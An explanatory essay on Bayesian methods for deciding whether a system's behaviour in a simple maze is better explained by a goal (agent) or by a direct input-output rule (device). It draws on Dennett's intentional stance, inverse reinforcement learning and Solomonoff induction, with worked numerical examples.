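# Telling agents from devices by their behaviour: Bayesian attribution of goals in simple environments

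## Two ways of explaining what a system does

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have long asked when it makes sense to explain a thing's behaviour by a goal. People explain a planet's orbit by forces and a hungry cat's behaviour by its goal of getting food, though physics governs both. The choice seems obvious in these cases, but it is harder when the thing is unfamiliar and the observer has only a record of its behaviour.

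A yellow triangle moves through a maze on a computer screen. It can go up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way, and the maze contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The triangle goes along a corridor, turns at a wall and arrives at the magenta balloon. Two observers explain this path differently, and both explanations fit it. One says the triangle was heading for the balloon. The other says it goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns right, and that in this maze anything moving that way ends up at the magenta balloon.

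*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a maze of this sort to turn the disagreement into a calculation. It treats the triangle as a *system*, which receives an input and returns an output at each time step, and calls the record of these inputs and outputs a *trajectory*. To describe the system as a *device* is to give its mapping from inputs to outputs directly. To describe it as an *agent* is to state what it optimises and work out its outputs from that. Every system can be described in both ways, but how well each description predicts its behaviour varies from case to case.

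### Dennett's three stances

The contrast comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Intentional Systems* (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the electrical energy through the circuits all the way to the printed move. This is the *physical stance*, which would succeed in principle but takes a hopeless amount of work for a computer. The player could instead take the *design stance*, which means following the program's instructions and assuming that the machine works as its makers designed it to. Or the player could take the *intentional stance*, which means ignoring the machine's insides and working out the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has about the board. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to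 predict from the program, so a human player's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent opponent.

A design-stance prediction fails when the machine breaks down. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and also when the design is not optimal or the observer is too weak a player to find the good move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the simpler example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if someone pumped the clock full of liquid helium, they would need physics to predict what it would do.

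The same essay describes the intentional stance as a procedure. The observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The problem is that this procedure yields beliefs and desires for any object. Dennett observes that the lectern in the lecture hall could pass for a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and the observer chose the lectern's beliefs and desires to fit, so they yield no new prediction. With people, animals and chess computers the stance does yield new predictions, and often no other method is practical.

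McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, use a thought experiment to explain how a goal can help predict behaviour even though the future cannot act on the present. A scientist has no notion of belief or desire and reasons only about physical objects. A ball bearing rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, within five seconds. On the floor below is a blob, 1 cm across, that never exceeds a certain speed. In over 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the chute the ball drops from within five seconds. The scientist wants to predict which half of the floor the blob will be on after three seconds. She knows how far it can travel in that time and from which places it could still reach the chute in the remaining two seconds. To arrive in time, the blob must be where those two regions overlap, which in this set-up is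 in the chute's half of the floor. She can therefore predict the middle of the blob's path from its expected end, without knowing anything about its mechanism.

McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation. It means expecting a thing to do whatever will achieve its goal in the actual world, which is too simple for many cases. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, Anne moves it to another box, and Sally comes back for it. An observer who reasons only from where the marble is will wrongly expect Sally to look in the second box. A better rule is to expect behaviour that would achieve the goal *if the agent's beliefs were true*. McGregor and Chrisley argue that their scientist would arrive at something like this rule once she considered which events can causally affect the object she is watching. Orseau and colleagues' general definition of an agent allows for false beliefs,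 since an agent's model of its environment may be imperfect. In their maze experiments, however, they compute each goal's best moves from the actual map.

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Orseau and colleagues use three examples from Dennett to show what they think should decide between the descriptions. In one, a stone falls in a parabola. Someone could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other curve. Newton's laws give the curve directly, so describing the stone as having a goal takes more words and predicts less.

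A thermostat is much harder to classify. It can be described as a device ("If the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("Keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally long and predict about the same behaviour. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that attributing a goal can show what varied behaviour has in common. An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by many different sights and smells. A physiologist would be unlikely to find anything that unites all those episodes and excludes the rest of what the animal does, but the goal of finding food does unite them. A simple thermostat has only one trigger and one switch, so attributing a goal to it adds little.

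Orseau and colleagues replace the game-playing computer with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network takes in a board position and outputs a move. It plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Without that search, the network only reacts, as the thermostat does. Yet a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a vast list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. A system can therefore be described as an agent even if it does no planning. However, an observer must be able to tell good Go moves from bad ones to predict anything from "it wants to win".

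Orseau and colleagues offer the device as a formal counterpart of Dennett's physical stance, and they set the design stance aside in a footnote. Arguably, though, their device looks more like the design stance. Predicting from the physical stance means starting from what a thing is made of and applying the laws of nature. The rule "When there is a wall in front, turn right" mentions no matter and no laws, and would hold equally of a triangle made of clockwork. Using it resembles predicting what the alarm clock will do from its dial. The resemblance is incomplete, because the design stance relies on what each part is for, and a bare mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't include any purpose. The mismatch doesn't affect the calculation, which compares predictions regardless of how they were derived. But a verdict of "device" means only that some direct rule predicted the outputs better than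 a goal did, and we can't infer anything about the system's physics from it.

### The tools, with small numbers

Turning "predicted better" into a number takes a few concepts from probability and decision theory. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, or in each state. For example, part of a policy might be "at this junction, go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1".

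A *Markov decision process* is a model of an environment in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the maze, the state is the triangle's position, and how it got there makes no difference. A *utility function*, which many papers call a reward function, represents a goal formally by assigning scores to states or histories, such as 1 for reaching the magenta balloon and 0 for everything else. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor such as 0.9 for each step of delay. If going left reaches the balloon on the third move and going right reaches it on the fifth, left is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and right is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so an agent with this utility function goes left.

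Real systems make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues allow their agents to make them too. An *ε-greedy agent* takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions to choose from, it takes the better one nine times in ten.

Suppose that on path A the triangle passes four junctions, each with a left and a right branch, and turns left, right, right, left. All four turns are on the shorter way to the magenta balloon, but only two are also on the shorter way to the red one. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed turns if that hypothesis is true. For an agent seeking magenta it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.656, and for an agent seeking red it is 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081. The device hypotheses are a rule that turns right nine times in ten, which also matches two of the four turns, and a rule that tosses a coin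 at every junction. The table gives the likelihood of each hypothesis for path A and for path B, on which the triangle turns right at all four junctions. Three of the turns on path B are the shorter way to red and two are the shorter way to magenta.

| Hypothesis | Path A: left, right, right, left | Path B: right four times |
|---|---|---|
| Agent seeking magenta | 0.6561 | 0.0081 |
| Agent seeking red | 0.0081 | 0.0729 |
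| Device that turns right | 0.0081 | 0.6561 |
| Device that tosses a coin | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The observer does not know in advance which goal or rule to test. A *mixture* therefore averages the predictions of many hypotheses, each weighted by its *prior*, the probability it had before anyone saw the behaviour. With equal weights within each mixture, the agent mixture gives path A a probability of (0.6561 + 0.0081) / 2 = 0.3321, and the device mixture gives it (0.0081 + 0.0625) / 2 = 0.0353. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a *posterior*, the probability after seeing the behaviour, by multiplying each one by its side's prior and dividing by the total. If agent and device each have a prior of one half, the posterior for "agent" is 0.3321 / (0.3321 + 0.0353), or about 0.90.

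Likelihoods shrink quickly as paths get longer, so the *negative log likelihood*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability, is easier to work with. A lower value means the path was better predicted. On path A, the agent mixture scores 1.10 and the device mixture 3.34. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, an observer can see how much each step adds to the total. For an agent with ε = 0.1, each expected turn adds about 0.11 and each unexpected turn adds 2.30.

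Equal priors don't work when the list of hypotheses is very long. A common alternative is to weight each hypothesis by its *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down in a chosen language. A hypothesis of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. For example, a device whose rule is "left, right, right, left" predicts path A with certainty, but writing down the turns takes at least four bits, so its weight is at most 1/16, or 0.0625. Path A has the same probability under the coin-tossing device, so copying the path into the hypothesis gains nothing over guessing. Description length also explains the earlier examples. The AlphaGo network takes many bits to write down as a list of numbers and few to write down as a goal, while the thermostat takes about the same number either way.

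### Which goal, and whether there is one

Path B shows why the question of whether the triangle is an agent needs to be separated from the question of which goal it would have if it were one. If an observer assumes that the triangle is an agent with one of the two goals, the posterior for the red balloon is 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0081), which is 0.90. But the path has a probability of only 0.0405 under the agent mixture, against 0.3593 under the device mixture, so when the observer also considers devices, the posterior is about 0.10 for "agent" and 0.90 for "device".

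*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the narrower problem of inferring a system's utility function from its behaviour, on the assumption that the system is an agent. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a utility function and looks for a good policy. The method has worked well with people. Orseau and colleagues cite work from 2009 in which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum inferred people's intentions from their actions by modelling people as rational planners. Assuming agency is harmless with people, but with an unknown system it takes for granted that the system is an agent at all. If that assumption is wrong, the ranking of goals won't reveal the mistake, because some goal always ranks highest. Orseau and colleagues use the methods of inverse reinforcement learning to model the system as an agent, then compare that explanation with one that treats it as a device.

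### As-if agency

Someone may still object that no score could show that the triangle *really* wants the balloon. People disagree about this even for simple machines. Some textbooks on artificial intelligence count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, but the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas held that such things at most behave like agents in some respects. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) avoids taking sides by studying *as-if agency*, or what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, leaving open whether a "true" agent must meet some further condition. It quotes an earlier definition of McGregor's, on which a system is an as-if agent, relative to some formal theory of rationality, when its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that theory would recommend. A theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves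 like an agent is worth having even if the thermostat lacks something important.

Dennett goes further and holds that if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense, and no further fact is needed. Whether this makes agency a property of the system or of the observer is a separate dispute, and the calculation does not depend on its outcome. Dennett made this point about his chess computer in 1971, when he argued that the predicted move is the same whether one calls what one ascribes to the machine beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

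In the as-if approach, McGregor and colleagues insist that a mechanistic description and a goal-based one are two explanations of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. The Bayesian comparison by Orseau and colleagues makes them compete, with posteriors that must add up to one. The two positions are compatible if the posterior is taken only to compare how well the descriptions predict behaviour. A triangle can have a mechanism and still be worth describing by a goal, as the AlphaGo network is. The 0.90 for path A measures how much better the goal-based predictions did than the rule-based ones, given the priors. It does not mean there is a 10% chance that the triangle contains nothing but rules.

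## How the Bayesian test defines devices and agents

The four-turn example in the previous section gave the observer two goals and two rules to choose from, and fixed the agent's error rate at one in ten. Orseau and colleagues do the same kind of calculation with fewer arbitrary choices. For a device, they average over every simple reactive rule the triangle could be following. For an agent, they also average over the possible error rates.

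### One mixture for each description

Write x for the inputs a system has received and y for the outputs it has returned. A device d is a function that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives d(y|x), the probability of the recorded outputs given the recorded inputs. The device mixture is the weighted average

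M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d · d(y|x),

where the sum runs over all the devices under consideration and the prior weights w_d add up to one.

An agent takes more specifying. The observer needs a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next input after any history and action. The observer also needs a utility function u that scores each history between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1. Together these fix the value of every action: the expected utility of the next step, plus γ times the expected value of the action after that. An agent with utility function u mostly takes an action of the highest value, and this is enough to work out π_u(y|x), the probability that such an agent would have produced the recorded outputs. The agent mixture averages over utility functions:

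M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y|x).

Formally, π_u and d are the same sort of object, since both turn a history into probabilities for the next output. They differ only in how the observer arrives at them.

Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

An observer with other prior odds can multiply them in. The same calculation gives each device or goal a posterior proportional to its prior weight times its likelihood. The test assumes that one of the two mixtures accounts for the behaviour, so their posterior probabilities add up to one even when both predict the trajectory very badly.

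### Devices: a reaction for every context

In the grid world, a device's input is the kind of cell in front of the triangle, in the direction of its last move. There are six kinds: wall, empty, and a balloon of each of the four colours. The device also has access to its last action. Orseau and colleagues call this pair a *context*, and six kinds of cell with four possible last actions give 24 contexts. A deterministic device is a table that assigns one action to each context. For example, one table makes the triangle repeat its last move unless it faces a wall, in which case it turns left. Each context can be assigned any of four actions, so there are 4^24 tables, or about 2.8 × 10^14.

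Adding up that many terms is unnecessary, because the contexts can be handled one at a time. Within a context, the device may have any probabilities for the four actions, as long as they sum to one, and the mixture averages over all such sets of probabilities with equal weight. The average has an exact form that depends only on counts. Let A be the number of actions, T_c the number of times the triangle was in context c, and T_{c,i} the number of times it then took action i. The device mixture is

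M_d(y|x) = ∏_c [ (A−1)! · ∏_i T_{c,i}! / (T_c + A − 1)! ].

On the first visit to a context, there is no evidence of what the device does there, so the mixture gives each of the four actions a probability of 1/4. After that, the probability of an action is the number of times it has already occurred in this context plus one, divided by the number of earlier visits plus four. If the triangle keeps doing the same thing, the probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on, approaching one. Multiplying the probabilities together gives the factorials in the formula. A context the triangle never enters contributes a factor of one, so most of the 24 contexts don't affect the result on a typical path.

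### Agents: best actions and mistakes

The agent hypothesis has four possible goals, one for each balloon, each with a prior weight of 1/4. Before scoring a trajectory, the observer must solve the maze's Markov decision process for each goal. One way is to work outwards from the balloon. Because of the discount, a cell's value falls with the number of moves needed to reach the balloon, so a best action in any cell is one that begins a shortest path. In a narrow corridor there is usually one best action. In an open room with the balloon up and to the right, there are two, moving up and moving right.

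An ε-greedy agent spreads the probability 1 − ε evenly over the tied best actions and ε evenly over the rest. With ε = 0.1 and two best actions out of four, each best action gets 0.45 and each of the others gets 0.05. The usual definition in reinforcement learning differs slightly, because the random move can also be a best action. Orseau and colleagues changed the definition so that they could average over ε exactly.

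Suppose that in T steps the triangle takes a best action T⁺ times. Leaving ties aside for a moment, the likelihood contains (1−ε) to the power T⁺ and ε to the power T − T⁺. The observer doesn't know ε, so every value from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, and the integral comes to

1 / ((T+1) · C(T,T⁺)),

where C(T,T⁺) is the number of ways of choosing T⁺ steps out of T. The expression has a simple reading. There are T + 1 possible totals of best actions, from none to all, and the mixture treats them as equally likely. Given the total, it treats every arrangement of the mistakes as equally likely too. To finish, the observer divides by the number of tied best actions at each step where the triangle took one of them, and by the number of other actions at each step where it didn't.

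If all ten actions are the best ones for a goal, with no ties, the path has a probability of 1/11 under that goal. If nine of the ten are best, the probability is 1/(11 × 10), divided by three because there were three wrong actions to choose from, which gives 1/330. A single mistake therefore makes the path thirty times less probable under that goal.

Because ε can be as high as 1, the definition of an agent includes some that almost never take a best action, which makes them more like something avoiding the balloon than something seeking it. These cases rarely matter in a corridor, because knowing that an agent avoids one of four actions barely helps predict which of the other three it will take. They can matter more where actions tie for best.

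### Ten steps in a maze

Suppose the triangle is moving right along a straight corridor with the magenta balloon at the far end and the other three balloons behind it. The record covers ten steps, all to the right. At each step, the previous action was "right" and the cell in front was empty, so there is only one context.

The agent mixture gives the path a probability of 1/4 for the goal times 1/11 for ten best actions in a row, or 1/44. For each of the other goals, the best move is left at every step, so the path would be ten mistakes out of ten, with a probability of 1/(11 × 3^10), or about one in 650,000, which is small enough to ignore. The device mixture gives the path a probability of 3! · 10!/13! = 1/286. With equal priors, the odds are 286/44, or 6.5 to 1 for "agent", and the posterior is 0.87. With a prior of one in ten for "agent", the posterior would be about 0.42.

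If the corridor is instead a staircase, one cell wide, the triangle alternately goes right and up. It faces a wall after every move, and goes up if it has just moved right and right if it has just moved up. That makes two contexts with five steps in each. The agent's figure is still 1/44. The device's is 3! · 5!/8! = 1/56 for each context, or 1/3136 for both, so the odds in favour of an agent rise to about 71 to 1.

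The device mixture learns each context separately. Seeing the triangle go up after a move to the right doesn't help predict what it does after a move up, so the first action in that new context again gets probability 1/4, the same action gets 2/5 the next time, and so on. The agent mixture includes a factor for the choice of goal only once. Every best action anywhere in the maze is then evidence for a low error rate, and the goal determines the right move even in cells the triangle has never visited.

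The device mixture gives a path an even lower probability if the triangle takes different actions in the same context. Suppose a longer path includes ten T-junctions, all entered from the left, and the way to the balloon is up at five and down at the other five. The device's input is the same at all ten, so they count as ten visits to one context. They contribute a factor of 3! · 5! · 5!/13!, or 1/72,072, to the path's probability under the device mixture, compared with 1/286 if the triangle had turned the same way every time. The mixed turns don't lower the path's probability under a goal at a known place.

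Ties between equally good moves favour the device instead. Suppose the triangle makes the same zigzag moves as on the staircase, but in a large open room with the balloon far away, up and to the right. It again passes through two contexts, five times each, so the device's figure remains 1/3136. But "up" and "right" are now equally good at every step, so the goal gives each a probability of only 1/2. Counting only that goal, the agent's figure is 1/44 divided by 2^10, or 1/45,056.

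| Ten steps | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor | 1/286 | 1/44 | 6.5 to 1 for agent |
| Staircase corridor | 1/3136 | 1/44 | 71 to 1 for agent |
| Zigzag across an open room | 1/3136 | 1/45,056 | 14 to 1 for device |

The triangle makes the same moves in the last two rows, but the rows differ in how much the goal narrows down the next move, compared with the simple rule "alternate".

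The result for the straight corridor is somewhat suspect. The test favours "agent", even though "keep going right" is about the simplest device there is and fits ten moves to the right perfectly. For T such moves, the odds in favour of "agent" are (T+2)(T+3)/24, which exceeds 400 to 1 at a hundred moves. This happens because the device side averages, in each context, over every possible set of four probabilities, most of them far from deterministic, while the agent side has only one unknown error rate, ε. Orseau and colleagues first describe devices that follow a table except for an ε chance of error, which would treat error the same way on both sides, but their formula gives each context its own distribution.

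The later paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used the stricter version. It took the agent and device mixtures as its formal criterion for whether a system that fails in a new environment is competently pursuing the wrong goal or has just stopped working. Orseau ran the grid-world experiment. The paper's device mixture gives equal weight to every table and has the device follow its table with one overall error rate. Applied to the examples here, with the same four goals, it would make the straight corridor a tie and give the staircase odds of about 4 to 1, because each new context would lower the device mixture's probability only by a factor of 4. The argument about contexts still holds, but odds like 71 to 1 depend a good deal on the first formula.

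### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as a component

The agent side adapts the method of *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which puts a prior on reward functions, treats each observed action as evidence, and reports the whole posterior. Ramachandran and Amir objected to the common practice of inferring a single reward function, because behaviour seldom provides enough evidence to determine one. In their example, a small decision process, the observed policy keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads at random back to that state or to one of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain the policy.

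They state that the person or system they observe does not explore in an ε-greedy way, and they model its errors differently. They make the probability of an action proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally from then on, and α expresses confidence in the agent's competence. Mistakes that lose more value are therefore rarer. Take a junction where the better branch reaches the balloon on the third move, with a discount of 0.9 per step and α = 10. The agent takes the better branch about 82% of the time if the other branch gets there on the fifth move, and about 99.9% of the time if the other branch needs twenty moves. An ε-greedy agent is equally likely to go wrong in both cases, which is less realistic but means that the formula for the agent mixture needs only a count of best actions.

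A bigger difference is that the two methods need different parts of Bayes' rule. The posterior for a reward function is its prior times its likelihood, divided by a constant that makes the posteriors sum to one. Ramachandran and Amir note that this constant is hard to compute, but that they don't need it because their sampling algorithm only compares one reward function with another. The comparison with devices does require the constant, which is M_g, the total probability of the behaviour under all the goals together.

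With four goals, M_g is a sum of four terms, but with a rich space of reward functions, computing it is a serious obstacle. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on approximation, because no one can calculate the posterior exactly outside a few special cases. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. They say it would be appealing to get the agent likelihood by training a reinforcement learning system on each candidate reward and seeing how often it produces the observed path, but that this is also intractable in practice.

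### Solomonoff's mixture over all computable devices

A device that sees one cell and remembers one action is a narrow example of a mechanism. For a general definition, Orseau and colleagues use a mixture that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 for predicting sequences. The mixture is defined using a programming language that can express any computation, usually called a universal Turing machine or *reference machine*. It contains every program that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next output, and it gives shorter programs more weight. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this weighting as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits, because no program has a weight of zero, and Occam's preference for simple explanations, because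 longer programs weigh less.

The mixture predicts almost as well as the best program in it, and the proof takes two lines. Let d* be any computable device. Since M_d is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w_{d*} · d*(y|x), it follows that

M_d(y|x) ≥ w_{d*} · d*(y|x).

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−ln M_d(y|x) ≤ −ln d*(y|x) + ln(1/w_{d*}).

For a program of ℓ bits, the last term is ℓ · ln 2, or about 0.69ℓ. If a 100-bit program describes the system exactly, an observer using the mixture has a negative log likelihood at most about 69 units higher than one who knew the program from the start. This limit applies to the whole trajectory, however long it is, so over a thousand steps the difference averages less than 0.07 per step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also bounds the number of wrong predictions at about 1.4 times the program's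 length when the sequence is deterministic, which is 140 here. The inequality for negative log likelihood holds for any mixture, and in the corridor it gives the ln 4 added to the agent side because the goal is unknown.

The choice of reference machine remains open. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that for any string, however complicated, some machine gives it a trivially short program. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to program lengths, the length of a translator from one language to the other, and Orseau and colleagues conclude that the prior's bias soon vanishes as the trajectory grows. For short trajectories, though, the choice of machine can change the result. Odds of 6.5 to 1 amount to 2.7 bits, so a machine on which the relevant devices are three bits shorter would reverse the verdict on the straight corridor.

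Solomonoff's mixture can't be computed exactly, and an approximation doesn't automatically inherit the guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose overall divergence from the exact mixture is at most η bits. In the worst case, its extra squared prediction error on a particular source of data is of the order of η divided by the source's prior weight. With η = 0.01 and a weight of 2^−20, that is around 10,000, while the exact mixture's own bound is of the order of 20. Such an error can arise if the approximation predicts badly after some very improbable opening. This hardly affects the average, but if a source always begins with that opening, the predictions for it are bad every time. Averaged over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only of the order of η.

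The worst case matters for the agent-device test because an observer usually wants to classify one system. If an approximate device mixture predicts some rare and complicated mechanism badly, M_d is too small and the posterior for "agent" is too large.

### Inverting AIXI

For agents, the counterpart of Solomonoff's mixture starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. Solomonoff's predictor only watches a sequence, whereas AIXI acts and receives rewards. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter gives AIXI every computable environment as a hypothesis, with weight 2^−ℓ for an environment whose program is ℓ bits long. At each step, AIXI discards the environments that contradict its history, calculates the total reward each possible plan would earn in each remaining environment, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted total. According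 to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Orseau, Legg and Hutter, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those weights, though others may do better in a particular environment.

AIXI uses rewards to choose actions. Orseau and colleagues propose the reverse, inferring goals from actions, which they call universal inverse reinforcement learning. The observer considers every computable utility function, weighting each by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its description length in bits. For each one, the observer works out what an optimal learner with that utility function would have done given the inputs, and compares this with the recorded outputs. The result is a mixture, so the inequality above applies. If the system is such a learner with a utility function of ℓ bits, the agent mixture's loss is at most 0.69ℓ greater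 than that of an observer who knew the goal.

The inequality guarantees less than it seems to, because it assumes that the observer knows how the learner forms its beliefs. A predictor can recover from a poor prior because it sees the next item of the sequence whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Hutter illustrates this with two worlds. In one, the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and in the other, the two actions swap roles. No agent can do well in both, and none can recover from a wrong first action. In another of his examples, exactly one action out of a huge number is ever rewarded. Finding it can take a number of errors exponential in the length of the environment's program, whereas a predictor's errors grow only in proportion to that length.

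As a result, AIXI's behaviour can depend on the reference machine forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs universal priors under which AIXI misbehaves drastically, and shows that it never explores enough to overcome its initial bias. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that, with a suitably bad prior, AIXI sticks to a given policy as long as that policy earns a tolerable reward, even when a better one exists. An observer who inverted AIXI on one machine while watching a learner built on another could therefore go on counting the learner's moves as mistakes, however much data was collected. On the device side, more data does correct for a difference in machines.

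The two idealised mixtures also overlap. A universal language can express a planner, so Solomonoff's device mixture contains programs that consist of a planner followed by a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of this planner, which they call an interpreter, to the description. (This can only apply to agents that a program can simulate, which excludes AIXI.) If the interpreter takes c bits, M_d is never smaller than 2^−c times M_g, so the odds for "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1. With a 20-bit interpreter, the limit would be about a million to one, whatever the system did. Partly to weaken this effect, they suggest the *speed prior*, which also penalises computing time. The problem does not arise in the grid world, where a device is a table with 24 entries, too small to hold a map of the maze. The odds for "agent"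 can therefore keep rising for as long as a triangle keeps taking the shortest way to a balloon through varied surroundings.

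## What the test says about paths in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on six paths in their grid world, using the 24-context devices and the four balloon goals from the previous section. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, so the triangle has no goal or program of its own to uncover, and the test uses only the record of those moves.

The table shows each path's negative log likelihood under the two mixtures, where lower is better. It also shows the posterior probability of "agent", starting from even odds. For comparison, an observer who always gives every move a probability of 1/4 scores ln 4, or about 1.39, per step.

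| Path | Device | Agent | Posterior for agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Roundabout way to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Changing goals, changes allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Changing goals, changes not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | 0.00 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

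### Circles and walls

The triangle runs in circles for 25 steps. Suppose it goes round a block of four empty cells, turning after every move. The cell in front is then always empty and only the last move varies, so there are four contexts, each always followed by the same action. One context comes up seven times and the other three six times each. By the formula in the previous section, a context visited n times, always with the same action, contributes a factor of 6/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)). The factor is 1/120 for seven visits and 1/84 for six. The product of the four factors is about one in 71 million, and its negative logarithm is 18.08.

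The paper's figure of 18.01 looks like a misprint for 18.08, since 37.48 − 18.08 = 19.40, which is the negative log posterior the paper gives for "agent".

The agent mixture's score of 37.48 is worse than the 34.66 (25 × ln 4) that random guessing would score. Each lap ends where it began, so half of its moves lead towards any given balloon and half lead away, which means that no goal helps to predict the path.

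On another path, the triangle goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns right. The paper's figures for this path are also inconsistent. The log-likelihoods differ by 25.46, but the paper gives 17.24 as the negative log posterior for "agent". The test favours "device" either way, since even the smaller number means odds of about 30 million to 1.

The discrepancy does matter for a remark by Orseau and colleagues, who say that this path seems more agent-like than random moves or running in circles, and that one may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". The path is slightly weaker evidence against an agent than the circles if 17.24 is right, and stronger evidence if 25.46 is right. Either way, it is far stronger evidence against an agent than the random path. The posterior therefore doesn't match the impression they describe, at least when the four balloons are the only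 goals considered.

### Direct and roundabout routes

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture scores 6.85 higher than the device mixture, which is odds of about 940 to 1. This is the smallest margin among the paths attributed to an agent, and Orseau and colleagues point out that the path can still be described fairly simply as a device's behaviour.

This result is also the most sensitive to the choice of device formula. The stricter version that Langosco and colleagues used, with one error rate for the whole table, would reduce the negative log probability of the circles from 18.08 to 8.80 (four contexts at ln 4 each, plus ln 26 for the unknown error rate). If the reduction for the direct path were similar, the device mixture would be favoured.

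The path to the blue balloon is a harder case, because the triangle takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough. In a grid, every move that isn't blocked takes the triangle one step nearer to the balloon or one step further away. If the triangle never bumped into a wall, it must have made 51 moves towards the balloon and 15 away from it. Over three quarters of its moves were then best moves, even though the route was nearly twice as long as necessary.

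Guessing would give a loss of 91.50 on this path. The device mixture does only a little better, at 83.53, while the agent mixture's loss is 72.04. The difference of 11.49 gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 for "agent", much higher than for the direct path. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the poor route. A long, winding path also has many more moves that might be predictable from the goal but not from the local context.

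The posterior doesn't measure how well the triangle pursues its goal, because a triangle that moves clumsily along a long path can get higher odds of being an agent than one that moves perfectly along a short path.

### Changing goals

On the fifth path, the triangle heads towards one balloon, turns away before reaching it and heads for the green one. (The paper once calls the first balloon magenta, but the rest of its description only makes sense if that balloon was blue.) If the triangle had any single goal, much of this path would be a mistake. The ordinary agent mixture scores 92.14 and the device scores 64.49, which gives odds of about a trillion to 1 in favour of "device".

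Someone who changes their mind still has goals, so Orseau and colleagues replaced the fixed goal with a *switching prior*, a method from data compression that averages over all possible sequences of goals. After step t, the triangle keeps its current goal with probability t/(t+1) and otherwise draws one afresh from the original four.

If the goal never changes, the probabilities of keeping it at each step are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product after t steps is 1/(t+1). Allowing the goal to change therefore adds a penalty of at most ln(t+1), or 3.9 after 50 steps. A change after step 20 replaces a factor of 20/21 with 1/21 and adds a factor of 1/4 for the choice of the new goal. This makes the sequence 80 times less probable and adds ln 80, or 4.4, to the penalty.

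On this path, the gain is much larger than the penalty. The agent's score falls from 92.14 to 30.30, and the verdict changes to "agent" with natural log-odds of 34.18, or odds of about 700 trillion to 1.

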